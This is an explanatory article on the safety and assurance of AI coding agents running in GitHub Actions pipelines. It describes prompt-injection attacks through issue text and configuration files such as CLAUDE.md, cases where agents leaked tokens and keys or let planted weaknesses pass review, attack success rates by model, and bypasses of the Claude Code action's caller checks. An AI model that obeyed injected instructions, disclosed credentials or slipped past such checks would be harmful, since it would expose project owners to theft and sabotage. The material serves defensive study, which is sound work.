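# Safety and Assurance of AI Coding Agents in Software Pipelines and GitHub Actions

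## How coding agents run in a software pipeline

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository of source code, calls tools such as a shell or a file editor, and changes code over many steps. Many programmers run one on their own computer, where they can watch it work. Agents now also run inside software pipelines, the automated systems that build, test, merge and release a program whenever its code changes. In a pipeline, an event in the repository starts the agent, which runs unattended with credentials that let it change the project. Research on the safety and assurance of these agents covers what can go wrong in such a run and what evidence would justify a team in allowing it.

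Software pipelines, which long predate coding agents, build a program and run its tests on every proposed change to check that the rest of the program still works. Once the team accepts the change, the pipeline may also package and publish the new version. Engineers call this CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. GitHub, a code-hosting service, offers pipelines through GitHub Actions, and most of the published work on agents in pipelines concerns that product.

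### The parts of GitHub Actions

A run begins with an event, such as somebody opening an issue (a bug report or a request), pushing a commit (a saved set of changes) or writing a comment. A timer or a person pressing a button can also start a run. GitHub then looks for workflows that list the event. A workflow is a text file in a fixed directory of the repository that defines one or more jobs. A job is a series of steps on one machine, the runner. According to GitHub's introduction to the product, each step is either a script or an "action", a reusable package of automation, and every run on GitHub's own machines gets a fresh virtual machine. A typical test workflow has one job with perhaps three steps: an action copies the code onto the runner, another installs the programming language, and a one-line script runs the tests.

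Many actions come from third parties, so a workflow often runs outside code alongside its own. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of the company's own agent product, explains that everything in a run shares one trust domain by default, and that every process on the machine can see the credentials stored in environment variables and configuration files.

Those credentials are either job tokens or secrets. GitHub issues a job token, the GITHUB_TOKEN, before each job. It lets the workflow act on its own repository, for instance to read code and write comments, within permissions that the workflow file can declare. The token expires when the job ends, and after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners, so a stolen one stops working within hours. A secret is a credential that the owner stores in the repository's settings and that a workflow refers to by name, such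 as the key to a package registry or to a model vendor's service. If a secret is stolen, it may keep working until somebody notices and revokes it.

Outsiders cannot push to a project's repository. Instead, they change their own copy, called a fork, and open a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that the maintainers can test and review before merging. The pipeline has to run a stranger's code to test it, and this is the source of the pipeline's classic security problem.

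### Two triggers for pull requests

GitHub has two events for an incoming pull request, and the difference between them matters a great deal for agents.

Under `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge commit, which is the project with the proposed change applied. A stranger who opens a pull request may therefore have rewritten the workflow itself. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the platform still runs the code but limits what an attacker could steal or damage. When the pull request comes from a fork, the job token is read-only, GitHub withholds all other secrets, and the repository's policy may require a maintainer to approve the run first.

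`pull_request_target` is triggered by the same activity but uses the workflow file from the default branch of the base repository, the project that would receive the change. The checkout step, which copies code onto the runner, also fetches that branch unless the workflow's author overrides it. Because only the project's own code runs by default, GitHub gives the workflow the base repository's secrets and a token with write access. Maintainers use this access for tasks such as labelling an outside contributor's pull request or posting a status check on it.

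The arrangement is safe as long as the run never executes anything from the fork. Developers often break that condition, usually because their tests need a secret, perhaps to reach a private registry. They choose the privileged trigger, check out the fork's version, and run the build. The fork's build file then executes with access to the project's secrets. Security engineers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub traces multiple supply-chain compromises to it.

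GitHub has tightened the defaults. In June, version 7 of its checkout action began refusing the common forms of the mistake, and GitHub scheduled the same change for older supported versions in July (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced that, from December 2, the platform would block the trigger itself in public repositories unless the owner's policy explicitly allows it. Private and internal repositories keep the old behaviour. The checkout protection does not cover code that a workflow fetches in other ways, and other events also run with secrets. One of them, `issue_comment`, fires when somebody comments on an issue or a pull request, and it starts the best-documented kind of agent run.

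### From a comment to a pushed branch

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an action that runs its coding agent, Claude Code, inside a workflow. The action's documentation, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, includes a sample workflow of about twenty lines.

Suppose a maintainer comments on a bug report, mentioning @claude and asking for a fix to a type error in the user dashboard. GitHub finds the workflow that is triggered by comments, and its job runs only if the comment contains the agent's name. Since this one does, GitHub provisions a Linux runner and issues the job token. The sample workflow requests permission to write to the code, issues and pull requests, to read the results of other pipeline runs, and to obtain an identity token.

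The checkout action copies the latest commit onto the runner. Anthropic's action then starts, using a key to the Claude service from the repository's secrets. Before the model does any work, the action checks that whoever triggered the run has write access to the repository and is not a bot, unless the workflow's author has listed exceptions. The run fails if either check fails.

The agent also needs an identity on GitHub. By default, the action authenticates as the Claude GitHub App, which an administrator has already installed on the repository, rather than with the job token. The action relies on the app's read and write access to code, issues and pull requests. The installation grants more than this, including write access to workflow files, because several Anthropic products share the app and GitHub does not let an owner accept only some of its permissions. An engineer who wants to know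 what the agent could do therefore has to look beyond the permissions in the workflow file. The choice of identity also affects testing, because GitHub does not start workflows for commits pushed with the job token, whereas the app's commits can trigger the project's tests.

Control then passes to the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. (Anthropic built this action on its Agent SDK, a library that other developers can also use to build agents.) The prompt combines the maintainer's request with material from the repository, including CLAUDE.md, a file of project conventions that Claude reads on every run. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to open the dashboard's source file. The harness checks the request against its permissions, carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs its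 next request. The model might search for other uses of the faulty function, edit two files, run a test, read the failure and edit again. The workflow file contains none of these steps because its author cannot list them in advance, though the author can cap the number of turns.

As it works, the agent updates a comment on the issue with its progress. When it has a fix, it pushes the commits to a branch, where the project's tests can run on them. Anthropic advises users to review the changes before merging.

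### Runs that nobody asks for

In the run above, a person typed a request and was presumably waiting for the answer. Anthropic calls this interactive mode. If the workflow file contains a prompt, the same action runs in automation mode, where the event starts the agent without a mention. By default, the results then go to the run's log, which someone has to open to read them.

One of Anthropic's sample workflows reviews pull requests when contributors open or update them. Another runs at 09:00 UTC each day and summarises the previous day's commits and the open issues. The second workflow's job token can read code and issues but not change them, and its agent has two GitHub tools, which list commits and issues. When run this way with a plain-text prompt, the agent has no shell and no access to GitHub's interface unless the workflow's author grants them.

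Checks on who started a run are less useful for scheduled runs. The write-access check does not apply because a timer starts the run. GitHub attributes the run to a user, usually whoever last changed the schedule, and the action's bot check uses that name. The name provides very little information about who wrote the issues the agent will read.

The review sample uses `pull_request`, so in a public repository the fork rule withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. Without them, the action has no key to the model and cannot review the code. Open-source projects arguably want help most with outsiders' contributions. A project that wants to review these automatically has a standing reason to switch to the privileged trigger, `pull_request_target`, which Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) regard as the natural choice for this purpose in *GitInject*, a study that ran attacks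 against agents in live workflows. Under GitHub's new default, projects have to make the switch deliberately, at least in public repositories, but they still have the same reason to make it.

### What the agents do, and how many there are

An agentic workflow is one in which a coding agent carries out at least one step. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual tasks as triaging issues, reviewing pull requests, modifying code, debugging tests and helping with releases. Triage means sorting new reports, typically by adding labels. It is a tempting first job for an agent because the work is dull and piles up, and a wrong label does little harm, but all the text the agent has to read comes from strangers.

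GitHub also has its own product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which can prepare documentation fixes, new unit tests and suggestions for tidying code overnight. GitHub's changelog gives 28 October 2026 as its general availability date.

Two studies found far more GitHub workflows for the Claude Code action than for the actions that run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or Google's Gemini CLI. The most recent figures come from a September 2026 search of GitHub's code, in which Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code action, 2,200 that refer to the Codex action and 1,600 that refer to the Gemini CLI action. Wang and colleagues started from a list of about a thousand actions, collected the workflows that call them, and found 5,212, 492 and 244 respectively. Because the two studies collected workflows differently, the gap between their counts does not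 measure growth.

These are counts of files, which don't show how often agents run. A file in an abandoned project may never run, while a busy repository may run one file hundreds of times a day. A search of public code also misses companies' private repositories. The label "AI" is loose too. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues could analyse, 160 were agents that could do things such as edit files or run commands. Another 572 used a language model in a more limited way, mostly to return text, and 301 contained no language model. The evidence suggests that there are tens of thousands of agentic workflow files, but nobody outside the vendors can say how many agent runs they produce.

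### Why assurance changes

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets stated safety and security claims. For example, a claim might be that one pipeline step can label a new issue and do nothing else. If the step is a ten-line script that looks for the word "crash" in the title, an engineer can check the claim by reading the script and the token's permissions. The claim then holds as long as nobody changes the file without review.

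Conventional pipelines fall a little short of that description. A step that runs the tests executes whatever the tests contain, and a third-party action can change without any change to the workflows that use it. Engineers can manage these risks by running outsider-controlled code without privileges and giving privileges only to code from the default branch. GitHub built its two triggers around this approach.

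An agent does not fit on either side of that line. When an agent replaces the ten lines, it reads the issue and picks a label. Its program is trustworthy in the old sense, since the maintainers chose it and no outsider has altered it, so it gets the credentials. But its behaviour depends on the text of the issue, which anyone with an account may have written. The workflow file shows an engineer what task the agent received and which tools it can use, but not what it will do with a future issue. Even the same issue may lead to different steps on a second run.

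Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. Older injection attacks on pipelines needed characters that a shell would parse as a command. Prompt injection works through the meaning of the text, as Wang and colleagues point out, so ordinary sentences are enough. GitHub's rule for the privileged trigger lets a workflow inspect a fork's code as data but never execute it. The rule protects much less when an agent does the inspecting, because the agent may follow instructions it finds in the code. Every vendor's agent that Isbarov and colleagues tested was vulnerable to at least one serious attack in some configuration.

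An agent that has been fooled acts with the workflow's authority. GitHub says the shared trust domain on the runner benefits deterministic automation by making steps fast and easy to combine, but can allow wide damage once one of the steps is an untrusted agent. GitHub's designers therefore assume that the agent will try to read and write things it should not. This is the right assumption even for a tool that mostly fixes documentation, partly because it also covers an agent that misbehaves because of a bug rather than an attack.

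A developer at a desk may see an agent propose a strange command and stop it, but nobody watches the agent on a runner, so the command has finished before anybody opens the log.

So the evidence has to come largely from outside the agent, through limits on what it can reach, checks on what it hands over, and repeated tests of how it behaves. An assurance case, the usual way to organize this evidence, is a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and to the conditions under which the claim holds. For the labelling agent, the main claim might rest on two narrower claims, that the agent's own credentials cannot change anything in the repository and that a separate step applies its answer only if the answer is on a fixed list of labels. An engineer can check both by reading configuration and a short script, whatever the model does. Only tests can support a claim that the agent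 picks the right label, and the results are specific to the model and configuration tested. Isbarov and colleagues limit their own findings in this way because a vendor can change either one at any time.

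## How outside text turns into instructions for the agent

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public projects. In December 2025, Daelman showed in *PromptPwnd* that an issue was enough to extract credentials from a workflow belonging to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The workflow used the agent to sort new issues and copied each issue's title and text into the prompt. The agent had access to a key for Google's model service, a Google Cloud token and a job token that could write to the repository. It was allowed to run four commands, one of which edited issues. Daelman filed an issue containing instructions on a private copy of the project with test credentials. The model followed the instructions and wrote the model service key and the job token into the issue's text, which anyone could have read on the real project.

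The workflow passed the issue through environment variables, a standard way to keep a shell from executing text as a command. This protected the shell, but the model still received the outsider's words. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

Daelman works for Aikido, which sells security scanners, and some of the broader claims rest on the company's word. Aikido counted at least five affected Fortune 500 companies but did not name them. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* attributed to him the claim that this was the first evidence of the problem in real software projects. His own post calls the work the first confirmed real-world demonstration in its opening summary, but one of the first verified instances in a later passage. Microsoft (2026) has since described the same pattern across vendors: a GitHub event supplies text, some of it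 from outsiders, and the workflow puts that text into a prompt and then acts on the model's output.

### Two paths from an issue to an action

Wang and colleagues split the pattern into two paths. In prompt-to-agent, outside text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools. If the agent treats the text as an instruction, it can act on it directly, as happened in the Gemini CLI workflow. In prompt-to-script, outside text influences the model's output, which a later script then uses, so the model itself needs no tools.

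The assumed attacker is an outsider or a low-privilege contributor who can open issues and pull requests and write comments, but cannot change the workflow files or the repository's settings, protected branches or secrets.

Both paths appear in the paper's main example, a simplified version of an issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository. When somebody opens an issue, the workflow's first job puts the title and body into a prompt that asks for suitable labels, and runs the Codex action on it. Codex returns a list of labels, which becomes the job's output. The second job reads the list and runs a short script that adds each label to the issue.

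So the issue's author can influence Codex, an agent with tools, and, through Codex's answer, a script that can change the repository, even though the maintainers wrote every instruction in the file.

### Five rules for tracing the text

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that looks for both paths without running anything. It uses taint analysis, an established technique that marks data as tainted if an attacker may control it, then follows that data through a program. The analyst has to specify where tainted data can enter (sources), where it could do harm (sinks), and what would stop it (sanitizers).

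TaintAWI represents each workflow as a graph. The nodes are values, such as an issue's title, and places where something runs, such as a step. Some edges show the order of execution, and others show where data can flow. Each node u has a taint state τ(u), which is ⊤ if the node is tainted and ⊥ if not. The notation u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v. For a call to an AI action A, Prompt(A) is the set of inputs that become part of the prompt, and Output(A) is the set of outputs that the model writes. `Src` is the set of sources, `Snk_P2A` is the set of prompt inputs to agentic actions (those whose model has tools), and `Snk_P2S` is the set of sensitive operations in later steps.

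| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | `u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤` | Text that an outsider can write starts out tainted. |
| 2. Propagation | `τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤` | Whatever tainted data flows into becomes tainted. |
| 3. Prompt-to-agent | `τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Snk_P2A → P2A` | Tainted data in the prompt of an agent with tools is a prompt-to-agent flaw. |
| 4. Output bridging | `τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤` | If the prompt is tainted, so is everything the model returns. |
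| 5. Prompt-to-script | `τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk_P2S → P2S` | A tainted model output that reaches a sensitive operation is a prompt-to-script flaw. |

In the labelling workflow, rule 1 taints the issue's title and body. The workflow inserts both into the Codex prompt, so rule 2 taints the prompt too. Because Codex is an agent with tools, rule 3 reports a prompt-to-agent flaw. Rule 4 then taints Codex's final message. Rule 2 spreads that taint to the first job's output, then to an environment variable in the second job, and then to the script's loop. The command in the loop edits an issue, and editing an issue is on the list of sinks, so rule 5 reports a prompt-to-script flaw.

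TaintAWI still has to check whether an outsider could start the run. The Codex action can restrict who triggers it, but this workflow sets the list of allowed users to a wildcard, so anyone who opens an issue starts the agent. TaintAWI therefore keeps both reports. It would keep them even if the prompt told the model to ignore injected instructions. It does not count such lines as sanitizers, because the model reads them in the same text as the attack.

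Rule 4 makes the only major assumption, which is that the outsider controls Codex's whole answer. Nothing in the workflow copies the issue's text into that answer, so a conventional taint analyser would find no connection between them. TaintAWI assumes the worst case, although a good model might have ignored the hostile text. The harm also depends on the script. This one treats each item in the list as a label name, so an outsider who controlled the answer could choose the labels but do little else by that route.

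The rules also miss text that an agent fetches for itself, because they track only text that the workflow puts into a prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend passing the agent only the issue's number and letting it retrieve the issue through a restricted command. The prompt then contains no tainted text, so no rule fires, but the agent still reads the same words. Daelman found that how the text reached the agent made little difference with Claude Code. When outsiders could trigger the workflow, Aikido could almost always get a privileged job token out of it, even if Claude had gathered the text with its own tools.

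### How common the two paths are

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows that call at least one AI action, taken from 10,792 repositories. TaintAWI produced 519 reports. The researchers reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or about 3.7 percent of the workflows. Others had already reported 153 of these, which remained unfixed, and 343 were previously unknown.

A workflow that looks exploitable may not be in practice, perhaps because a secret is missing or the run always fails, and manual review won't catch every such case. TaintAWI also misses some flaws. The researchers found 13 real ones among 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not. Maintainers' responses provide limited outside confirmation. The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases, but for 102 of those the repository offered no private way to report a vulnerability. Maintainers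 responded to 26 cases and accepted or fixed 24.

Surprisingly, most of the 496 confirmed cases involved a plain model call rather than an agent with tools. Of these cases, 419 (84.5 percent) were prompt-to-script and 103 (20.8 percent) were prompt-to-agent, with 26 counted as both. GitHub's `actions/ai-inference`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounted for 393 cases (79.2 percent). Wang and colleagues class this action as a plain model call, although Daelman points out that it has an option to connect the model to GitHub's tools.

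About half of the 795 workflows in the corpus that call `actions/ai-inference` were among the confirmed cases, compared with 13 of the 5,212 that call the Claude Code action. One likely reason for the difference is that the Claude Code action checks by default who started the run, while `actions/ai-inference` has no such check.

Copying is another reason. GitHub publishes starter templates, including one that summarises each new issue in a sentence and posts the summary as a comment. The model in that workflow could only write the sentence. But GitHub Actions inserted the sentence into the text of a shell command before the shell parsed it, so punctuation in the summary could end the quotation early, and the shell would run the rest as a command. The step also held a token that could write to issues. In late February 2026 GitHub changed the template to pass the summary through an environment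 variable, which the shell treats as data. Repositories that had already copied the file kept the old version. These copies account for 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports, so a fair part of the prevalence figure reflects the spread of a single mistake.

Google's example workflow for scheduled triage had a subtler fault. Gemini read a batch of issues and returned a list of issue numbers with labels for each, and a script then applied the labels. The script checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to an issue in the batch, so text in one issue could change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. More than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant before Google corrected it.

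Scanners that trace text only as far as the prompt miss this whole category. Wang and colleagues tested four of them for comparison. Each found between 66 and 78 of the 496 cases, and every case they found was prompt-to-agent. The comparison favors TaintAWI because its own reports define the list of 496, but stopping at the prompt clearly explains the gap, since TaintAWI found only 103 cases with rule 4 switched off.

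The two templates can be repaired with conventional security engineering. A script should treat a model's answer like input from a web form, keeping it out of command text and checking it against a list of permitted values. This works even if the model is easily manipulated. No comparable repair exists for an agent that reads text from strangers and has its own tools. Whether an attack on such an agent succeeds depends partly on how the text reaches it.

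### Files that the harness trusts

A pull request can add or change the files from which the agent takes its instructions. Claude Code reads project guidance from CLAUDE.md, Codex from AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI from GEMINI.md. Isbarov and colleagues found that all three harnesses load this file as authoritative guidance before the agent looks at the proposed change. Since the checkout step copies the project with the change applied, the file on the runner may be the version an outsider submitted. The outsider is then also writing instructions for the agent that reviews their code, an attack called configuration-file injection.

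When a pull request's description contains a hostile sentence, the model has to judge whether it is an instruction or just part of the material, and training can improve that judgement. But the harness presents a configuration file's contents as the project's own guidance, and the model cannot tell whether the maintainers wrote them. A model that obeys them is behaving as its vendor intended. Isbarov and colleagues argue that vendors cannot simply stop trusting these files, because a project's real conventions have to reach the agent somehow, and a file the agent could freely disregard would not serve that purpose.

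In one case, the harness acted on an outsider's file without the model making any choice. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how the Claude Code action handled `.mcp.json`, a file that lists MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent additional tools. Before version 1.0.74, the action read this file from the pull request's branch and enabled every server on the list. An outsider could therefore use the file to run arbitrary code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution*, which appears to concern the same flaw, traces it to two of the action's settings, one that loaded project settings from the working directory and another that enabled all of the project's servers unconditionally.

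Checking who started the agent did not prevent the attack, because a maintainer would trigger it by asking Claude to look at the pull request. Version 1.0.74 fixed the vulnerability by restoring `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` directory from the base branch before the agent starts. A pull request can still propose new settings, but they have no effect on the run that reviews it.

GitHub's distinction between its two pull request triggers only partly protects against configuration files. The ordinary `pull_request` trigger limits what a stranger's code can do, but not what a stranger's text can lead the agent to do. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that this weakens the protection against two of their attacks, stealing the job token and corrupting the agent's review. Stealing the key to the Gemini service required the privileged trigger, `pull_request_target`.

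### Nine models, two ways in

Isbarov and colleagues measured how much it matters which route an attack takes to reach the agent. Their framework, GitInject, creates a temporary GitHub repository, opens a pull request or issue containing an attack, lets the real workflow run, then inspects the result and deletes the repository. For each of nine models, they compared attacks in the text of a pull request or issue with attacks in a configuration file. One configuration-file attack tried to make the agent disclose a credential, and the other tried to get a planted weakness past the agent's review.

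| Model | Succeeded through pull request or issue text | Succeeded through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

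The GPT models faced fewer text attacks because the Codex workflow handles only pull requests. Six of the nine models resisted every text attack they faced, and only gpt-4o-mini, the oldest model on the list, resisted none. Attacks through configuration files succeeded against seven of the nine. Only claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack.

The table leaves out a text attack that ran up the owner's bill by making the agent produce as much output as possible. It worked against claude-opus-4-7, gpt-5 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The attacker requested more of the work the agent was already doing, which gives a model little reason to refuse.

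To check that the route made the difference rather than the wording, the researchers delivered identical attacks through configuration files and pull request text, with the same model and workflow. They tested two attacks on each of the seven models for which configuration-file attacks had already worked. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the attack succeeded only through the configuration file. In the other four, it succeeded through both routes. These models were selected because they were vulnerable, but if the two models for which configuration-file attacks had failed are included, the route still changed the outcome in ten of 18 cases, which is a large effect.

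The Gemini key provides the clearest comparison. Gemini CLI withholds the key from the commands its agent runs. An instruction in the pull request's text to recover the key from elsewhere on the runner failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models. The same instruction succeeded every time when it was in GEMINI.md.

Rewording the attacks made no difference either. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, then tested each paraphrase on claude-sonnet-4-5, once through CLAUDE.md and once through the pull request. All 20 paraphrases worked through CLAUDE.md and none worked through the pull request.

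Isbarov and colleagues also ported two of the Claude Code attacks to GitLab, another code host with its own pipelines, and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When placed in the configuration file, each attack succeeded in all five runs on each of the three platforms. When placed in the pull request's text, both attacks failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, they extracted the token in all five runs and corrupted the review in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent gives a pull request's text the same standing as a configuration file, but they did not instrument it to check. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so these results do not evaluate any product that either company sells.

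Five runs is a small sample. The researchers calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43.4 percent per run, and one that succeeded every time could have a rate as low as 56.6 percent. For claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4, "resisted" means that ten attempts against each model failed, across two attacks. The vendors have had the details since the tests and may have changed their products.

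Google's example workflow ships with the `pull_request` trigger, but the researchers switched it to `pull_request_target` so that the workflow would have its secrets when an outsider opened a pull request. Google documents this option with a security warning. The Gemini results therefore describe a configuration that a project has to choose. The Claude and Codex workflows kept the `pull_request` trigger, so a pull request from a fork runs without the model key. A public project using them is exposed to outsiders in this way only if it supplies the key by another route.

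### Whether better models will remove the problem

The two models that resisted configuration-file attacks, claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4, are the newest that Isbarov and colleagues tested from Anthropic and OpenAI. Older models from both companies complied, which looks like progress at those two companies. Google's newest model, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, is the most capable Gemini tested and complied with both configuration-file attacks, although it resisted a text attack that worked on the two older Gemini models. The researchers do not claim to know why claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 resisted. The reason might be training, general capability, or the system prompt, which the harness supplies in products like these.

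*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger data set from a public competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The attacker controlled one piece of the material that an agent read, such as a file or an email. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent carry out a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, some of them reviewing pull requests.

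Participants' attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios had the lowest success rate of the three settings, at 2.51 percent, compared with 4.82 percent for agents using general tools such as email.

Within a family, the stronger model tended to hold up better. Attacks succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against the smaller Haiku 4.5, both higher rates than against Opus. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Across families, the link nearly disappears. The correlation between attack success and scores on a test of difficult science questions was −0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent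 on that test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues infer that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Isbarov and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, BIPIA, even found more capable models to be more susceptible, so a team can't assume that a model that writes better code is harder to fool.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single exchange, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess, but they have less to guess in a public repository, where the workflow file shows anyone the prompt and often the tools. The rates also exclude attacks that the agent mentions in its final reply, which understates the risk in unattended runs, where those attacks have still done their damage. Counting the harmful action alone,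 the rates were 1 to 3 percent for the more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and about 16 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Low success rates also offer less protection when attackers can keep trying. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of working attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5 percent success rate would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Opening 200 pull requests would draw attention, but an attacker could first test attacks on a private copy of the workflow.

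Some of the flaws described above would remain even with a perfect model, because they lie in the harness and the scripts. The Claude Code action started an outsider's MCP servers without any input from the model. In GitHub's summary template, an apostrophe in a benign summary could have broken the shell command.

Guidance files fall somewhere in between. To resist a hostile CLAUDE.md, a model has to recognise a malicious instruction in a file it has been told to follow. An instruction to publish a credential is suspicious wherever it appears, but one that narrows the scope of a review could easily be genuine. A model that refused every such instruction would annoy the maintainers who write them. Even so, claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 resisted both kinds of malicious instruction in runs by Isbarov and colleagues.

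The researchers still advise against relying on the next release. During the study, vendors expanded the files that can steer an agent beyond Markdown guidance to include custom commands and custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not attack these newer mechanisms, so the good results for claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 apply only to guidance files.

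## Who may start an agent and what it may read

A team that cannot rely on the model to ignore hostile text can try to keep that text away from it. Ordinary code can check whether the person who triggered an event may start the agent, and can limit which files, issues and comments the agent reads. A run needs both controls because an authorized maintainer may point the agent at an issue that a stranger wrote.

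### Checks on whoever starts the run

Workflows usually check that the person starting an agent has write access to the repository, and the Claude Code action does this by default. People who can already push code have less to gain from tricking an agent into pushing it for them.

The action's other default check rejects bots. Anthropic says this is to prevent loops, since an agent that answers comments could otherwise trigger itself by commenting. Scheduled runs skip the write-access check, so an agent that summarises open issues every night reads strangers' text that nobody has vouched for, and only the controls on what it may read can help.

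Some workflows start only for users on an allowlist. Others start only when somebody applies a particular label, so a maintainer can read the issue first. GitHub's approval policy for runs from forks lets maintainers review pull requests in the same way. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, GitHub Agentic Workflows ignores pull requests from forks unless the workflow's author lists the forks to admit, and it can hold any workflow for manual approval.

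In public repositories, GitHub also holds runs it finds suspicious. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that a collaborator with write access must release them through an authenticated web session. A team can't base an assurance claim on this protection because GitHub has not disclosed its detection signals.

All these checks use write access, or something close to it, to decide who may start a run. GitHub (2026) has since introduced actor rules, so an organisation can let a contributor push code without letting them start workflows.

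### How rare the checks are

Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions they analysed offered any control over who could call them. Some of these actions contained no language model, so the problem is slightly less widespread than this count suggests. The two most widely used coding-agent actions, for Claude Code and Codex, do have such controls and appear in about 5,700 of the 13,392 workflows in the study. The other eight actions that appear in at least 100 workflows each had none.

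The researchers' scanner found 881 workflows in which outside text could reach an agent's prompt or a sensitive script if no guard stopped it. In 362 of these, or 41 percent, an effective guard in the workflow itself kept outsiders from starting the run.

| Where the guard came from | Workflows |
|---|---|
| The action only | 306 |
| The workflow's author only | 27 |
| Both | 29 |
| No effective guard | 519 |

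Authors had therefore added an effective guard of their own in just 56 workflows. A list that admitted everybody did not count.

Whether an action checks the caller by default seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic publishes a second, more basic action that runs the same agent without this check. Wang and colleagues confirmed 20 exploitable cases among the 227 workflows that use it, or 8.8 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the main action. People who choose the basic action may differ in other ways, such as wanting to build their own triggers, so the missing check may not explain the whole gap. Even so, these figures make it hard to conclude that workflow authors will add the check themselves.

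### A check that trusted every App

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a way past the default write-access check in Anthropic's action. The code looked up permissions for human users but passed any GitHub App, the kind of account that automated services use. Its developers apparently assumed that an App could act on a repository only if an administrator had installed it there.

That assumption is false on public repositories, where an App can open an issue even if nobody has installed it there. An attacker could register an App, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue on the target repository. The write-access check would then let the run proceed.

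In interactive mode, where the agent answers a mention, a second check confirmed that the actor was human, but automation mode had no such check. RyotaK showed that a malicious issue could then lead the agent to disclose the credentials the action uses to obtain a GitHub token with write access to code and workflow files. One of the exposed workflows was in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the code that every user of the action runs.

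RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the human check to automation mode. The comment beside the new line of code still gives its purpose as preventing loops. The details became public in June.

The action's options can reopen the same gap. `allowed_bots` admits bots by name, along with any text they copy from elsewhere, such as release notes in an automated dependency update. Admitting every bot would largely undo the January fix, because anyone can register a GitHub App.

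The `allowed_non_write_users` option lets people without write access start the agent. In its security guidance, Anthropic called the option risky and said to use it only in workflows with very limited permissions, such as one that can only write to issues. RyotaK argues that even this is too much access, because permission to write to issues includes permission to edit other people's issues, and the run still holds the key to the model service. At the time, the action also published a summary of each run, where a tricked agent could leak secrets.

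Anthropic's triage workflow and its official example both set the option to a wildcard, and many projects copied the example. RyotaK showed how an attacker could combine such a workflow with a stricter one in the same repository. The attacker would use the open triage agent to obtain a token that can edit issues, wait for a maintainer to ask Claude for help, and change the maintainer's issue before the stricter workflow's agent read it. The stricter workflow's check would still pass because the maintainer made the request.

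Anthropic responded by turning the public summary off by default and making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, still advises against the option.

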